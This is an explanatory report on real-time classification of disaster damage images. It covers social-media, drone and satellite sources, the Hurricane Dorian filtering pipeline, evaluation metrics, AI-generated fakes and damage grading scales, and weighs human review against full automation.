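# Human review and automation in classifying disaster images in real time

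## Damage assessment after a disaster and the terms used

Disaster image classification uses trained computer models to sort photographs, drone images and satellite images taken after an earthquake, storm, flood or fire, and to grade the damage they show. Emergency agencies and humanitarian organisations use these models because the images arrive faster than people can look through them. The models make mistakes, so many systems also involve people, in tasks ranging from checking every result to labelling training examples.

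Classifying disaster images in real time supports rapid damage assessment, a first estimate of what a disaster has damaged, where and how badly, made while the response is still under way. Traditionally experts travel to the area, photograph damaged structures, interview people and write a report for planners. Imran, Qazi and colleagues (2020) write in *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images* that the target is the first 48 to 72 hours, and that the usual obstacles are too few experts and severe conditions in the places they have to reach.

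### Who assesses damage, and what depends on it

In the United States, a local government or Tribal Nation makes the initial damage assessment. The state then reviews it, and state and federal staff normally validate it together. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, describes this process in its *Preliminary Damage Assessment Guide* (2025), which applies to disasters from July 2025 onward. The findings are used in the request for a presidential disaster declaration, which determines which jurisdictions are eligible for federal aid and of what type. They also inform the state's long-term recovery strategy. Under the guide, "FEMA validates damage, it does not identify damage." Its staff must confirm damage visually and review the documents, though in some circumstances they can do so from photographs at a desk. A classifier can help a county find damaged houses, but its output does not replace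 that confirmation.

International agencies work to similar deadlines. Qehaja, in *Better crisis data, faster recovery* (2026), lists decisions that must be made quickly: which roads to reopen first, where to start clearing debris, and which hospitals and schools need urgent repair. Qehaja leads the assessments team at the crisis bureau of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), whose RAPIDA service aims to establish within 72 hours what a disaster has damaged, who it has affected and where recovery should begin. The World Food Programme's *The 72-Hour Assessment Approach* calls for less at first, a "good enough" snapshot of the priority areas and the number of people who need help, followed by field checks and a revised report within 7 to 10 days.

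Damage assessment is urgent partly because people may be trapped under rubble. *Major Earthquakes of the Past Decade (2000-2010)*, a review of how authorities managed those disasters, cites a comparison of three earlier earthquakes in which 85–95% of the survivors pulled from the rubble were rescued within 24 hours. In earthquakes in Turkey and China, only half of those trapped for two to six days survived. Much of this rescue work happens without a map. Murakami, Takemoto and Sakamoto estimate in *Study on Search and Rescue Operations in the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake* that neighbours, relatives and friends carried out about 67% of the rescues in Kobe, or 45% if only half of the injured had needed rescuing. A damage map that arrives on the second or third day is too late for most of those rescues. It is more likely to help direct outside teams and inform decisions about roads, shelter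 and aid.

The damage assessment after the double earthquake in Venezuela on 24 June 2026 developed in stages. A European radar satellite passed over the next day, and on 29 June ESA's *Sentinel-1 shows ground displacement after Venezuela earthquakes* (2026) presented the resulting map, which showed how far the ground had moved but not which buildings were damaged. Six days after the shocks, CBS News' *Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors* reported a NASA estimate that 58,000 buildings might be damaged or destroyed. Drone surveys and engineering inspections then refined the early analysis, as Qehaja recounts, and the debris estimate eventually reached 2.1 million tonnes.

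### Three sources of images

People post photographs on social media within moments of a disaster (Weber, Marzo and colleagues, 2020, *Detecting natural disasters, damage, and incidents in the wild*). A picture taken from street level can show a cracked wall or a flooded ground floor that is invisible from above, though sharpness varies with the phone and the distance. The main drawback is that, even after a keyword search, a large share of the images has nothing to do with the disaster, and some that look relevant show only a smoking chimney or a fireplace. Photographs with no location attached are also hard to map. People also need working networks to post pictures, so the worst-hit places may send the fewest. After an earthquake in Pakistan, there was no communication service for three days, according to *Major Earthquakes of the Past Decade (2000-2010)*.

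Drones photograph chosen neighbourhoods in far more detail than satellites. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report resolutions of 2 to 5 centimetres per pixel for drones and 30 to 50 for satellites. A house ten metres wide therefore spans 200 to 500 pixels in a drone image and 20 to 33 in a satellite image. The greater detail also means more data to move. At recent disasters, drone teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day and often had to physically carry the files to decision-makers. Because of slow transmission and the need for sleep, decision-makers saw the images at least a day after the flight. In Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026), a developer of CLARKE, the university's drone-image system, says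 it produces assessments in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours.

CLARKE grades damage to buildings already on a map rather than searching the image for them. It uses building footprints, which are outlines from a map dataset laid over the aerial image, and does not correct a footprint that is misaligned with its house. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes nine exercise missions in which a crew surveys the area from directly overhead, a data manager runs the model, and the grades go out as a map layer, a picture or a spreadsheet of addresses. Drone coverage has gaps where weather, a flight ban or the size of the area prevents crews from flying.

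Satellite images cover whole cities and regions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the European Union's Copernicus rapid mapping service orders new satellite images of a disaster area and produces damage maps within a few hours, still largely by having experts read the images by eye. Reading images this way is slow, costly and hard to scale up when several disasters strike at once.

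Cloud is the other common problem. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 building footprints in the Black River scene and 17,000 of 61,000 in the Montego Bay scene, according to *HASTE* (2026), an account of a damage-mapping platform and its use by Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab. Radar works through cloud, and the lab has used it where optical images failed. Even a clear scene shows little more than roofs and surroundings. FEMA classifies flood damage to a conventional house as minor or major depending on whether the water reached the electrical outlets, which overhead images cannot show.

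The same building can receive a different damage label depending on the source of the image. Manzini and colleagues warn that labels from drone images and satellite images follow significantly different distributions, so a model trained on one should not be used to assess the other. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026) analyses 74,128 labels from a dataset in which drones, crewed aircraft and satellites photographed some of the same buildings. Ground truth is the answer evaluators score a system against. Ideally it is an inspector's finding at the building, but in practice it is often another person's reading of the same image. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on.

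### From volunteers to classifiers

The first way to read images in bulk was to recruit more people. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, volunteers around the world traced roads and buildings from satellite images into OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and later projects asked crowds to tag messages and photographs. Two systems from 2014, AIDR and MicroMappers, combined crowds with machines. AIDR monitors social media during disasters, and MicroMappers gives people items to tag. The later image system described in *AI for Disaster Rapid Damage Assessment from Microblogs* (Imran, Qazi and colleagues, 2022) extends AIDR and uses MicroMappers to collect reviewers' answers. For satellite images, the equivalent step was xBD, a public dataset that Gupta and colleagues released in 2019. Its 23,000 images cover six types of disaster, with damage labelled on a common scale, the Joint Damage Scale.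 The first competition based on it drew more than 2,000 submissions.

### Training a classifier

Engineers use datasets like these to train a damage classifier, a model that grades the damage shown in an image or to a building within it. The severity grade might be none, mild or severe. Before classification, many systems use a relevance filter to discard images unrelated to the disaster, such as advertisements and cartoons.

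To train a model, people first label each image with the right answer. To check the quality of the labels, Weber and colleagues gave paid workers batches of 100 images, 15 of which had known answers, and kept a batch only if the worker got more than 85% of those right. The model is a long calculation that turns pixel values into a score for each grade, using millions of adjustable numbers. For each training image, a program compares the scores with the human label and adjusts the numbers so that the correct grade would score a little higher next time. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. Teams often start from a network already trained on everyday photographs and adjust it with disaster images, which is called fine-tuning.

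Engineers test a trained model on labelled images they kept out of training. Imran and colleagues had 11,510 images of severe damage, 3,762 of mild damage and 10,548 of none, and held back 20% for testing. The score measures how well the model agrees with human labels on images like those in the training set. It doesn't show whether the labels were right, and it may overstate how well the model will do if the next disaster looks different. Manzini and colleagues used a harder test, training on six disasters and testing on four others.

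### What the scores mean

Suppose a system processes 1,000 images, of which 100 show damage. The base rate, the share of all items that are in fact damaged, is 10%. The system flags 120 images as damaged and is right about 80 of them. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged as damaged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not damaged | 40 | 860 | 900 |
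| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system checks 1,000 images, 100 of which show damage. It flags 80 of the damaged images and 40 undamaged ones, and correctly leaves the other 860 undamaged images unflagged. Accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly, which is (80 + 860) / 1,000, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged images that show damage, which is 80 / 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of damaged images that the system flags, which is 80 / 100, or 80%. Low precision wastes crews' time on undamaged buildings, and low recall leaves damaged buildings off their list.

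The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. It is 0.73 for the damaged class and 0.97 for the undamaged class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Weighted F1 multiplies each class score by that class's share of the images and adds the results, so here the undamaged class counts nine times as much as the damaged class.

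If 900 of 1,000 images show no damage, a system that labels every image "no damage" is 90% accurate but finds none of the damaged buildings.

| Measure | Classifier above | Always "no damage" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |
| Precision, damaged class | 67% | undefined, nothing flagged |
| Recall, damaged class | 80% | 0% |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Only recall and macro F1 show the failure clearly. For example, Imran and colleagues gave their damage model's F1 score as 83% in 2020, while their 2022 paper reports a macro F1 of 0.737 and puts the weighted F1, 0.83, in a footnote. If the test images had the same mix of damage grades as the full set, these two averages imply an F1 score of about 0.4 for mild damage.

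Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the model stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 images show damage, and the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates don't change, it finds 8 damaged images and wrongly flags 44 others, so precision drops from 67% to about 15%. A model tested on a collection with many damaged images can therefore have much lower precision on a stream of mostly undamaged scenes.

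### What people do, and what full automation leaves out

In this report, full automation means that the classifier's output reaches its users without a person checking it first. Human-in-the-loop means that people check, correct or train the classifier while it is in use. Which term applies to a system depends on what people do in it.

Checking each output individually is the opposite of full automation. Manzini and colleagues did this in their first hurricane deployments, inspecting every output before emergency managers received it. How well the check works depends on the reviewers' attention, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should overrule it.

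Auditing a sample of images takes less work than reviewing every one. Reviewers check the sample to learn how often the system errs and on what kinds of images, as trained emergency volunteers did during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. But unless the system holds its output back until the audit is done, users receive the images outside the sample unchecked, so the process is fully automated for those images, however careful the audit is.

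Almost every classifier described here relies on human labels of some sort, so a system still counts as fully automated if the labelling for training ends before the disaster starts. Labelling puts people in the loop only when they label images from the disaster in progress and engineers use those labels to train or retrain the model, which is then event-specific. One person can do two of these jobs at once. Imran and colleagues wanted their reviewers' corrections both to catch mistakes as they happened and to improve the system for later deployments.

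Having a person in charge of the response doesn't mean that anyone has checked the damage grades. If an emergency manager sends a crew to a street because the map shows heavy damage, the decision is human, but the classification behind it was fully automated if nobody compared the map with the images. Some systems use deferral, a rule by which the system handles some items itself and passes the others to a person, so full automation and individual checking can both occur in the same disaster.

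## Removing duplicate and irrelevant images

Systems that process social media images have to remove duplicates as well as irrelevant pictures. In one well-documented case, the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha ran its image system during Hurricane Dorian in 2019 with the Community Emergency Response Team of Montgomery County, Maryland, whose trained volunteers assist professional responders.

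The volunteers had previously done this work by hand. They searched Twitter by hashtag, read each tweet for clues such as its location and the user's profile, copied pictures of damage into a shared document, and sent a summary to agencies such as FEMA. Most of their tools could not pick out tweets with pictures, so they had to open each tweet to check. Imran and colleagues switched on the automatic system on 30 August, two days before the storm reached the Bahamas, and ran it until 14 September.

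### How an image passed through the system

The system collected English-language tweets that matched any of 13 keywords, 12 of which contained "Dorian" and one of which was "PuertoRico". The published list had no keyword for the Bahamas, where the storm barely moved while at Category 5 strength, so the system would have missed a photograph from there unless the post named the storm.

The system next checked the link to each picture. A retweet carries the same link as the original, so the system kept a hash table of the links it had already seen. A hash table computes a storage position from the link, so a lookup takes about the same time however many links the table holds. This check takes almost no computing time and avoids downloading the same file thousands of times.

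Different links can still lead to the same picture, and people also crop pictures, resize them or add text. To catch these copies, the system ran each downloaded image through VGG16, an image-recognition network, and used the numbers from one of its last layers as a description of the image. It then measured the Euclidean distance, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², between this description, *a*, and the description of each earlier image, *b*. Identical pictures have a distance of zero, and the system treated a new image as a duplicate if its distance to any earlier image was under 20.

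The 2017 version of the system instead compared images by perceptual hash, a string of bits that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the file. Nguyen, Ofli and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Image Filtering on Social Networks Using Deep Learning and Perceptual Hashing*, measured the difference between two hashes by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the bits differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2. To choose a threshold, they inspected pairs with distances from 0 to 20 from a set of 1,100 images. Accuracy was high up to a distance of 10 and dropped sharply after that, so they set the limit at 10.

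The later threshold of 20 has less evidence to support it. Imran and colleagues write only that it worked best in their setting and that they did not focus on finding the optimal value. Network features depend on what a picture shows, so heavy cropping or added text should affect them less. For the same reason, photographs of two different wrecked roofs might have similar features. The Dorian papers do not report how many distinct photographs the check discarded by mistake.

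Images that passed the duplicate check went to the relevance filter, another VGG16 network, for detecting cartoons, celebrities, banners and advertisements. The papers give its F1 score as 98%. The remaining images went to the damage classifier.

| Stage | Number | Share of downloaded images |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets collected | 6,890,106 | – |
| Distinct image links | 280,063 | – |
| Images downloaded | 279,819 | 100% |
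| Unique images | 119,767 | 42.8% |
| Relevant images | 77,580 | 27.7% |
| Images graded as damaged | 26,386 | 9.4% |

The introduction to the 2020 paper gives the number of relevant images as about 160,000, but its results table gives 77,580, as does the 2022 paper by Imran and colleagues. The larger figure is probably a mistake, since it is close to the number of images the system marked as duplicates, 160,052.

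### What duplicate removal saves

Imran and colleagues report that the system filtered out about 90% of the images. By the counts in their table, 63% of the removed images were duplicates, 17% were junk, and 20% were images that the damage classifier graded as showing no damage. Removing duplicates, which involves no judgement about damage, therefore accounted for most of the reduction.

The share of images removed as duplicates was also highest when the most images were arriving. On 2 September, the busiest day, the system downloaded 43,337 images and classified 13,859 (32%) as unique. From 6 to 13 September, as the volume fell, the unique share was between 56% and 63%.

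Copies can also distort a damage estimate, because people repost the worst pictures most. Nguyen and colleagues tested their filters on labelled images from a typhoon, a hurricane and two earthquakes. After they removed irrelevant images, the duplicate check removed 58% of the pictures showing severe damage, 50% of those showing mild damage and 30% of those showing none. Counting the raw images would have overestimated the share that showed severe damage.

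Duplicates waste labelling money too. In a simulation with a $6,000 budget and a price of $1 per label, Nguyen and colleagues found that 1,178 of the 6,000 labels went to duplicates. Those duplicates also made the damage classifier look better than it was, because copies of the same picture appeared in the training and test sets. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.69 with the duplicates and 0.65 without them.

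### What the junk filter's 98% measures

Nguyen and colleagues' annotators had graded only damage, so the researchers had to infer which images were relevant. They assumed that every picture labelled as severe or mild damage was relevant. To find irrelevant pictures, they ran those labelled as showing no damage through a network that recognises everyday objects and selected the ones it placed in certain common categories, including websites, suits, menus, televisions and street signs. They collected 3,518 irrelevant images this way and added a similar number of damage pictures.

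The filter had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.97 on the 20% of these images held back for testing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this near-perfect result to how different the two classes look; a collapsed house, for example, is easy to tell apart from a screenshot. Harder cases, such as a crowded shelter or a rescue boat on a calm river, were in neither class unless the object network placed them in one of its listed categories. The list can also exclude images that are useful to responders, such as a clear street sign in an undamaged scene, which may help them locate damage nearby.

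Nguyen and colleagues also applied the filter to the other 27,526 labelled images, which was a more informative test. It removed 8,886 of 18,186 undamaged images, almost half. It also removed 212 of 7,501 images of severe damage (2.8%) and 164 of 1,839 images of mild damage (8.9%). They call these losses acceptable given the filter's 2% error margin, but the loss of mild damage was more than four times that margin. Partial damage is less obvious in a picture, so a filter trained mostly on severe examples is more likely to discard it.

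### What "relevant" means

In the Dorian results, a relevant image is one that the system did not recognise as a duplicate or as junk, so it was not necessarily useful. Many of the relevant images were maps of the storm's track, and experts reviewing the grades found that the damage classifier had marked many of these maps as mild damage.

Whether an image is useful depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues point out that logos and banners would be the most relevant images for someone tracking which news agencies were covering a disaster, while a damage assessor needs images of buildings, roads and bridges. They add that humanitarian organisations have different needs, so a team may have to adapt or rebuild the filter when a crisis starts.

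An image can also be useful in appearance and still come from another disaster, or from no real place at all. These examples show how the properties come apart:

| Image | Not junk | From this event | Photograph of a real scene | Useful for assessing damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the storm's track | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wrecked house from an earlier hurricane | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI-generated picture of a flooded street | Yes | No | No | No |
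| Damaged house with no known location | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited |
| Intact bridge after the storm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for planning routes |

The junk filter addresses only the first column. The keyword search gives some evidence for the second column, but anyone can attach a storm's hashtag to an old picture. Nguyen and colleagues state that they did not evaluate whether images were genuine and left that to future work.

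### The discarded images nobody checked

The Maryland volunteers reviewed only the damage classifier's output, after a fully automated step had removed duplicate and irrelevant images. No reviewer saw the 160,052 images that the system treated as duplicates or the 42,187 unique images that the junk filter discarded.

The volunteers graded only images that had passed the filters, so the recall calculated from their answers does not count damaged images that the filters removed. Suppose the junk filter keeps 96% of damaged images, roughly as it did in the 2017 test, and the damage classifier finds 80% of those. The whole system then finds 0.96 × 0.80, or 77%, of damaged images before counting losses from the duplicate check, but the recall calculated from graded images would be 80%.

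A small audit would have narrowed this uncertainty. If a reviewer checked a random sample of 300 of the 42,187 images the junk filter discarded and found no damage in any of them, then with 95% confidence, at most about 1% of the discards, or about 420 images, would show damage. If the reviewer did find damage, those examples would show what kinds of images the filter was wrongly discarding.

### Access to social media since 2019

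The Dorian system depended on Twitter's live feed. Since Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X, it has heavily restricted access and introduced subscriptions costing up to several thousand dollars (Onizuka, 2026, *Vous voulez publier automatiquement un lien sur X ?*). X now also sells access at $0.005 per post read, according to *X API Pay Per Use* (Akdogan, 2026), an article on the blog of Circleboom, which itself sells X data.

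At that price, collecting Dorian's 6.9 million tweets would cost about $34,450, or $1.31 for every image the system graded as showing damage. Many of those tweets were retweets or had no picture, so a narrower search would cost less. But the search query would then do some of the filtering, and its mistakes would be even harder to notice because the system never receives the excluded posts.

TikTok is an alternative source of images. Fuad and Qian (2026), in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, used its research interface to collect videos of flooding in Detroit. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so they removed duplicates by comparing how the frames looked. Searches covering 2016 to 2025 left 676 unique flood frames, far fewer than a city-wide damage map would need. The videos also supplied speech, on-screen text and viewers' comments, which can help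 to locate a scene.

### Old and AI-generated images

The duplicate check used during Hurricane Dorian compared each picture only with others the system had collected since 30 August 2019. If someone posted a 2016 photograph of a house wrecked by Hurricane Matthew, the check would count it as unique the first time it appeared. The junk filter should also let it through, and the classifier might well grade it as severe damage.

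The same distance check could catch many recycled pictures if a team ran it against an archive of earlier disasters, because a match would show that the picture was older than the storm. Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026) plan to release one possible archive, the collection of 1.24 million disaster images from 2018 to 2023 described in *DisasterVLG*. The check would still miss any old photograph that was not in the archive.

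Checking for earlier copies would also miss a newly generated image, which has no earlier original. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a wave of invented severe-weather posts, including viral videos with alarming warnings for a single state. In November, emergency officials in Fannin County, Georgia, said AI-generated misinformation was complicating their recovery from catastrophic flooding (The Atlanta Focal, *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery*, 2026). *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) reports that rumours spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up and that the confusion slows disaster relief. A damage classifier offers little protection, because a convincing fake flood image shows the same brown water and half-submerged cars as a real one.

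Detection software may be an unreliable way to screen out AI-generated images, judging by tests on video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. They tested seven conventional detectors using AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real clip, so guessing gives 50%. The detectors had scored between 68% and 99% on earlier public datasets, but they averaged between 44% and 57% on the new clips.

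When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing videos on social media, the proportion of fakes caught by a group of specially trained models fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Most images that a disaster system receives have already been through this kind of handling. These figures indicate the size of the problem, but they are not the error rate to expect on damage photographs, because detection may work differently on still photographs and the benchmark covers many crises besides natural disasters.

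Human reviewers did not reliably spot the fakes either. They recognised as fake 69% of the videos from open-source generators, 53% of those from commercial ones, and 41% of those from the generator whose videos they missed most often. All five reviewers accepted 633 of the fakes as real. Sending a suspicious image to a person therefore helps only if that person has evidence beyond the image itself.

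*CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text on disaster posts, treats the problem as weighing evidence rather than deciding who wrote a message. Its test material includes accurate posts that an AI wrote from verified facts, because a machine-written post can be true. For an image, the evidence could be the account that posted it, the time, the location, or a second photograph of the same street. The Maryland volunteers had checked some of these clues when they searched by hand. The review page for Dorian showed them an image and its predicted grade, which is enough to judge visible damage but not where the image came from.

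### Newer relevance filters

Using a post's text along with its image also improves the sorting. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) describes a model that assigns crisis tweets to humanitarian categories. Its macro F1 was 82.2% with text and image, 69.1% with the image alone and 64.3% with the text alone. The Dorian filters used text for the keyword search and only the image for every later step.

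A team can now also describe the images it wants in words. A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and returns a written answer, so it can filter for relevance without training examples. Fuad and Qian asked Llama 3.2, an open model with 11 billion parameters, whether each of 13,485 images showed flooding. Its precision was 0.98, but its recall was 0.74, so it missed about a quarter of the flood images. Missing relevant images is the more harmful kind of error for a filter that discards images before anyone sees them.

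The precision is higher because almost three quarters of the images showed floods. Fuad and Qian's figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the other images. In a feed where only one image in ten shows flooding, the same error rates would give a precision of about 68%.

Fuad and Qian then trained the model further on labelled flood images, which took about ten hours on a single graphics card. The model made five mistakes on 1,821 test images, an accuracy of 99.73%. That figure may be too high. The paper gives the number of training images as 11,664 in one place and 13,484 in another, and the second number would leave no images in the dataset for a separate test set. Even if the test images were kept separate from the training images, they came from the same dataset rather than from a new flood.

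Diba and colleagues, whose team includes some of the researchers behind the Dorian system, used a vision-language model on a much larger scale. They began with over 7 million images from Twitter and removed about 2 million duplicates using hashes and colour comparisons. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, then screened the remaining 5 million for visible disaster content and kept about 1.2 million, roughly a quarter. The Dorian system's junk filter had kept 65% of unique images. The collections differ, so these rates don't show which filter was more accurate. But requiring visible disaster content is stricter than excluding cartoons and advertisements, and it should also remove storm-track maps.

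Their human checks again focus on the images that passed. Experts examined 1,500 test images and found that 0.9% of the disaster-type labels needed correcting. Other AI models produced those labels later in the process, so the result is evidence about how well the 1.2 million images were labelled. It doesn't measure how many real disaster scenes were among the 3.8 million images the filter discarded.

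## Grading and ranking damage severity

Images that pass the filters go to the damage classifier, which grades the severity of damage in a whole photograph or to a single building. Systems for street-level photographs and systems for aerial images use different scales, so the same damage can get different grades.

### The two scales

The Dorian system graded each photograph as a whole, on three levels. Imran and colleagues define severe damage as fully destroyed houses, buildings or bridges, mild damage as partially destroyed ones, and none as little or no damage. These definitions leave much to the annotator's judgment. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (Zhang, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels but adds written criteria, most of which depend on whether people can still use the structure. Damage to a building is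 severe if the building is uninhabitable or structurally unsafe, and mild if the building is still usable and no more than half the roof is damaged.

Systems that use overhead imagery usually grade each building on the four-level Joint Damage Scale. Its sources include HAZUS, a US framework for analysing natural hazards, and the European earthquake scale EMS-98, according to *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026). The table paraphrases the criteria that Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) quote in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*.

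| Grade | Structure and fire | Water, mud and lava |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | No structural damage, missing shingles or burn marks | No sign of water |
| Minor damage | Partly burnt, parts of the roof missing, or visible cracks | Water around the building, or lava nearby |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or the roof has collapsed | Water or mud surrounds the building, or lava is encroaching on it |
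| Destroyed | Scorched, completely collapsed or gone | Water or mud covers part or all of the building |

A grade for a whole photograph doesn't show how many buildings are damaged or which ones. A street with one collapsed house and nine intact ones can get the same "severe" grade as a street with ten collapsed houses. The Joint Damage Scale avoids this problem, but it puts different kinds of damage on a single scale. In *Damage-TriageFormer*, Xiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out that annotators may give "major" both to a roof that has lost much of its covering and to a building whose load-bearing parts have partly failed, although the first needs a tarpaulin and a roofer and the second needs a structural engineer. Their scheme therefore has five classes: undamaged, partial roof damage, total roof damage, partial structural damage and total structural collapse. The threshold between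 partial and total is 50% of the affected area.

Grades from different scales do not always correspond. A house with sound walls that has lost the covering from 60% of its roof would probably count as severely damaged under Zhang and colleagues' criteria, because it exceeds their 50% limit for mild damage. On a literal reading of the Joint Damage Scale, it has only minor damage, because parts of the roof are missing but nothing has collapsed. The meaning of "damaged" also varies. *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* merges minor damage with no damage, so this house would count as undamaged, whereas Guo and colleagues count any grade above "no damage" as damaged in most of their tests.

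### Images that fit the scales badly

Floods are hard to grade on both scales. A flooded house is usually still standing, so "partially destroyed" describes it poorly. The Joint Damage Scale grades flood damage by the water around the building, but its wording for minor and major damage is nearly identical. It also counts a house as destroyed if water covers part of it, although the owners may be able to repair it once the water drains. The grade can depend on when the satellite passes, because a house graded "destroyed" at the peak of the flood may show no sign of water three days later.

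Guo and colleagues measured how much grading flood damage depends on seeing a building's surroundings. They trained one classifier on images cropped to the building and a narrow rim, and another on images that included the area around it. Removing the surroundings lowered macro F1 by 0.09 on floods and by only 0.01 on other disasters.

Collages have no single correct grade. A before-and-after pair, for example, shows the same house with no damage and with severe damage. An interior photograph can show damage that makes a house uninhabitable but isn't visible from above, such as a fallen ceiling or a soaked living room, but it gives little idea of the state of the whole building. A wide aerial view may contain hundreds of buildings, so one grade for the picture would not help anyone decide which street to visit.

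The experts who reviewed the Dorian system's output could mark an image "don't know or can't judge". They did so for 1,086 of 29,136 images (3.7%), including blurred pictures, close-ups and images containing text. The classifier had no such option and had to assign one of its three grades.

Grading several kinds of damage separately makes a photograph's grade more informative. *Decoding the Disaster* (Yin, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) grades six kinds as low, medium or high: flooding, buildings, road access, vegetation, infrastructure and debris. A flooded street of intact houses can then be high for flooding and low for building damage. The system also gives each photograph an overall level, which does not preserve that distinction.

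### Grading a whole photograph

Like the duplicate check and the relevance filter, the Dorian damage classifier used VGG16, a network design from 2014. It started from a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. A network of this kind grades a picture in four steps:

1. Software resizes the photograph to 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers.
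2. Thirteen layers of small filters pass over the picture. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers respond to textures and parts of objects. Along the way the network halves the width and height of its grid five times, from 224 to 7.
3. Three more layers combine these responses into one score per class. The ImageNet version produces 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object. To grade damage, engineers replace them with three and continue training on disaster photographs.
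4. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for grade *k* is e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j), where *z* stands for the scores. Scores of 0.5 for none, 1.5 for mild and 3.0 for severe become 6%, 17% and 77%, and the system reports "severe".

The gap between the macro F1 of 0.737 and the weighted F1 of 0.83 that Imran and colleagues report for this classifier comes mostly from mild damage, which makes up only 14.6% of their labelled images. Suppose that the test images had the same mix and that the classifier did equally well on severe and undamaged images. An F1 of about 0.90 for those two grades and 0.41 for mild damage then reproduces both averages:

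- Macro F1: (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.41) / 3 = 0.74
- Weighted F1: 0.854 × 0.90 + 0.146 × 0.41 = 0.83

Mild damage is harder to grade because it borders on both other grades, so an image near either boundary can be given the wrong grade. More examples would only partly fix this.

### Grading buildings from above

Aerial systems have to grade many buildings in one image. In the drone system that Manzini and colleagues used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, mapping software stitched overlapping photographs into a single map. A neural network called an Attention U-Net then assigned a damage grade to every pixel. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image to summarise its contents, and the second half expands the summary back to full size, with shortcuts between the halves to preserve fine detail. The attention part gives more weight to the relevant areas.

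To grade a building, the system lays building footprints over the graded pixels and counts only the pixels inside each footprint. The building gets the grade with the most pixels.

For example, suppose the roof of a house 10 metres square has partly collapsed on one side. At 5 centimetres per pixel, the house covers 40,000 pixels. The table shows possible pixel counts with the footprint in the right place and with it shifted one metre towards the intact side. The shifted footprint misses a strip of 4,000 damaged pixels and takes in 4,000 pixels of lawn, which have no damage grade.

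| Pixel label | Footprint in place | Footprint 1 metre off |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Minor damage | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Major damage | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| Destroyed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Not a building | 0 | 4,000 |
| **Grade for the house** | **Major damage** | **No damage** |

A small shift moves the house from major damage to no damage, skipping minor damage, because the count does not use the order of the grades.

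Misplaced footprints changed many grades in practice too. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes Dekle Beach, Florida, after Hurricane Helene, where correcting 46 footprints by hand changed the grades of 39.1% of buildings. Image resolution had a larger effect. The drone team had shrunk the image to send it over a weak connection, and 82.6% of the grades from the small version differed from those from the full-size one. The researchers judged the grades from the small version invalid and did not pass them on. Both percentages measure how often the grades changed, not how often they were wrong.

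Other systems average the network's scores instead of counting pixels, so pixels with a high score for one grade have more influence. Suppose three pixels lie under a footprint. Two have scores of 0.55 for minor and 0.45 for major damage, and the third has 0.10 and 0.90. Counting pixels gives a grade of minor, two to one, while averaging gives major, 0.60 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues use averages for all the pixel-based models they compare.

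Manzini and colleagues compared eight network designs on drone images of four disasters absent from the training data. The Attention U-Net had the highest macro F1, 0.554, compared with 0.531 for a plain U-Net and 0.175 for random guessing. It scored 0.524 with uncorrected footprints. The four designs based on vision transformers, a more recent type of network, scored lower than both U-Nets, between 0.119 and 0.372.

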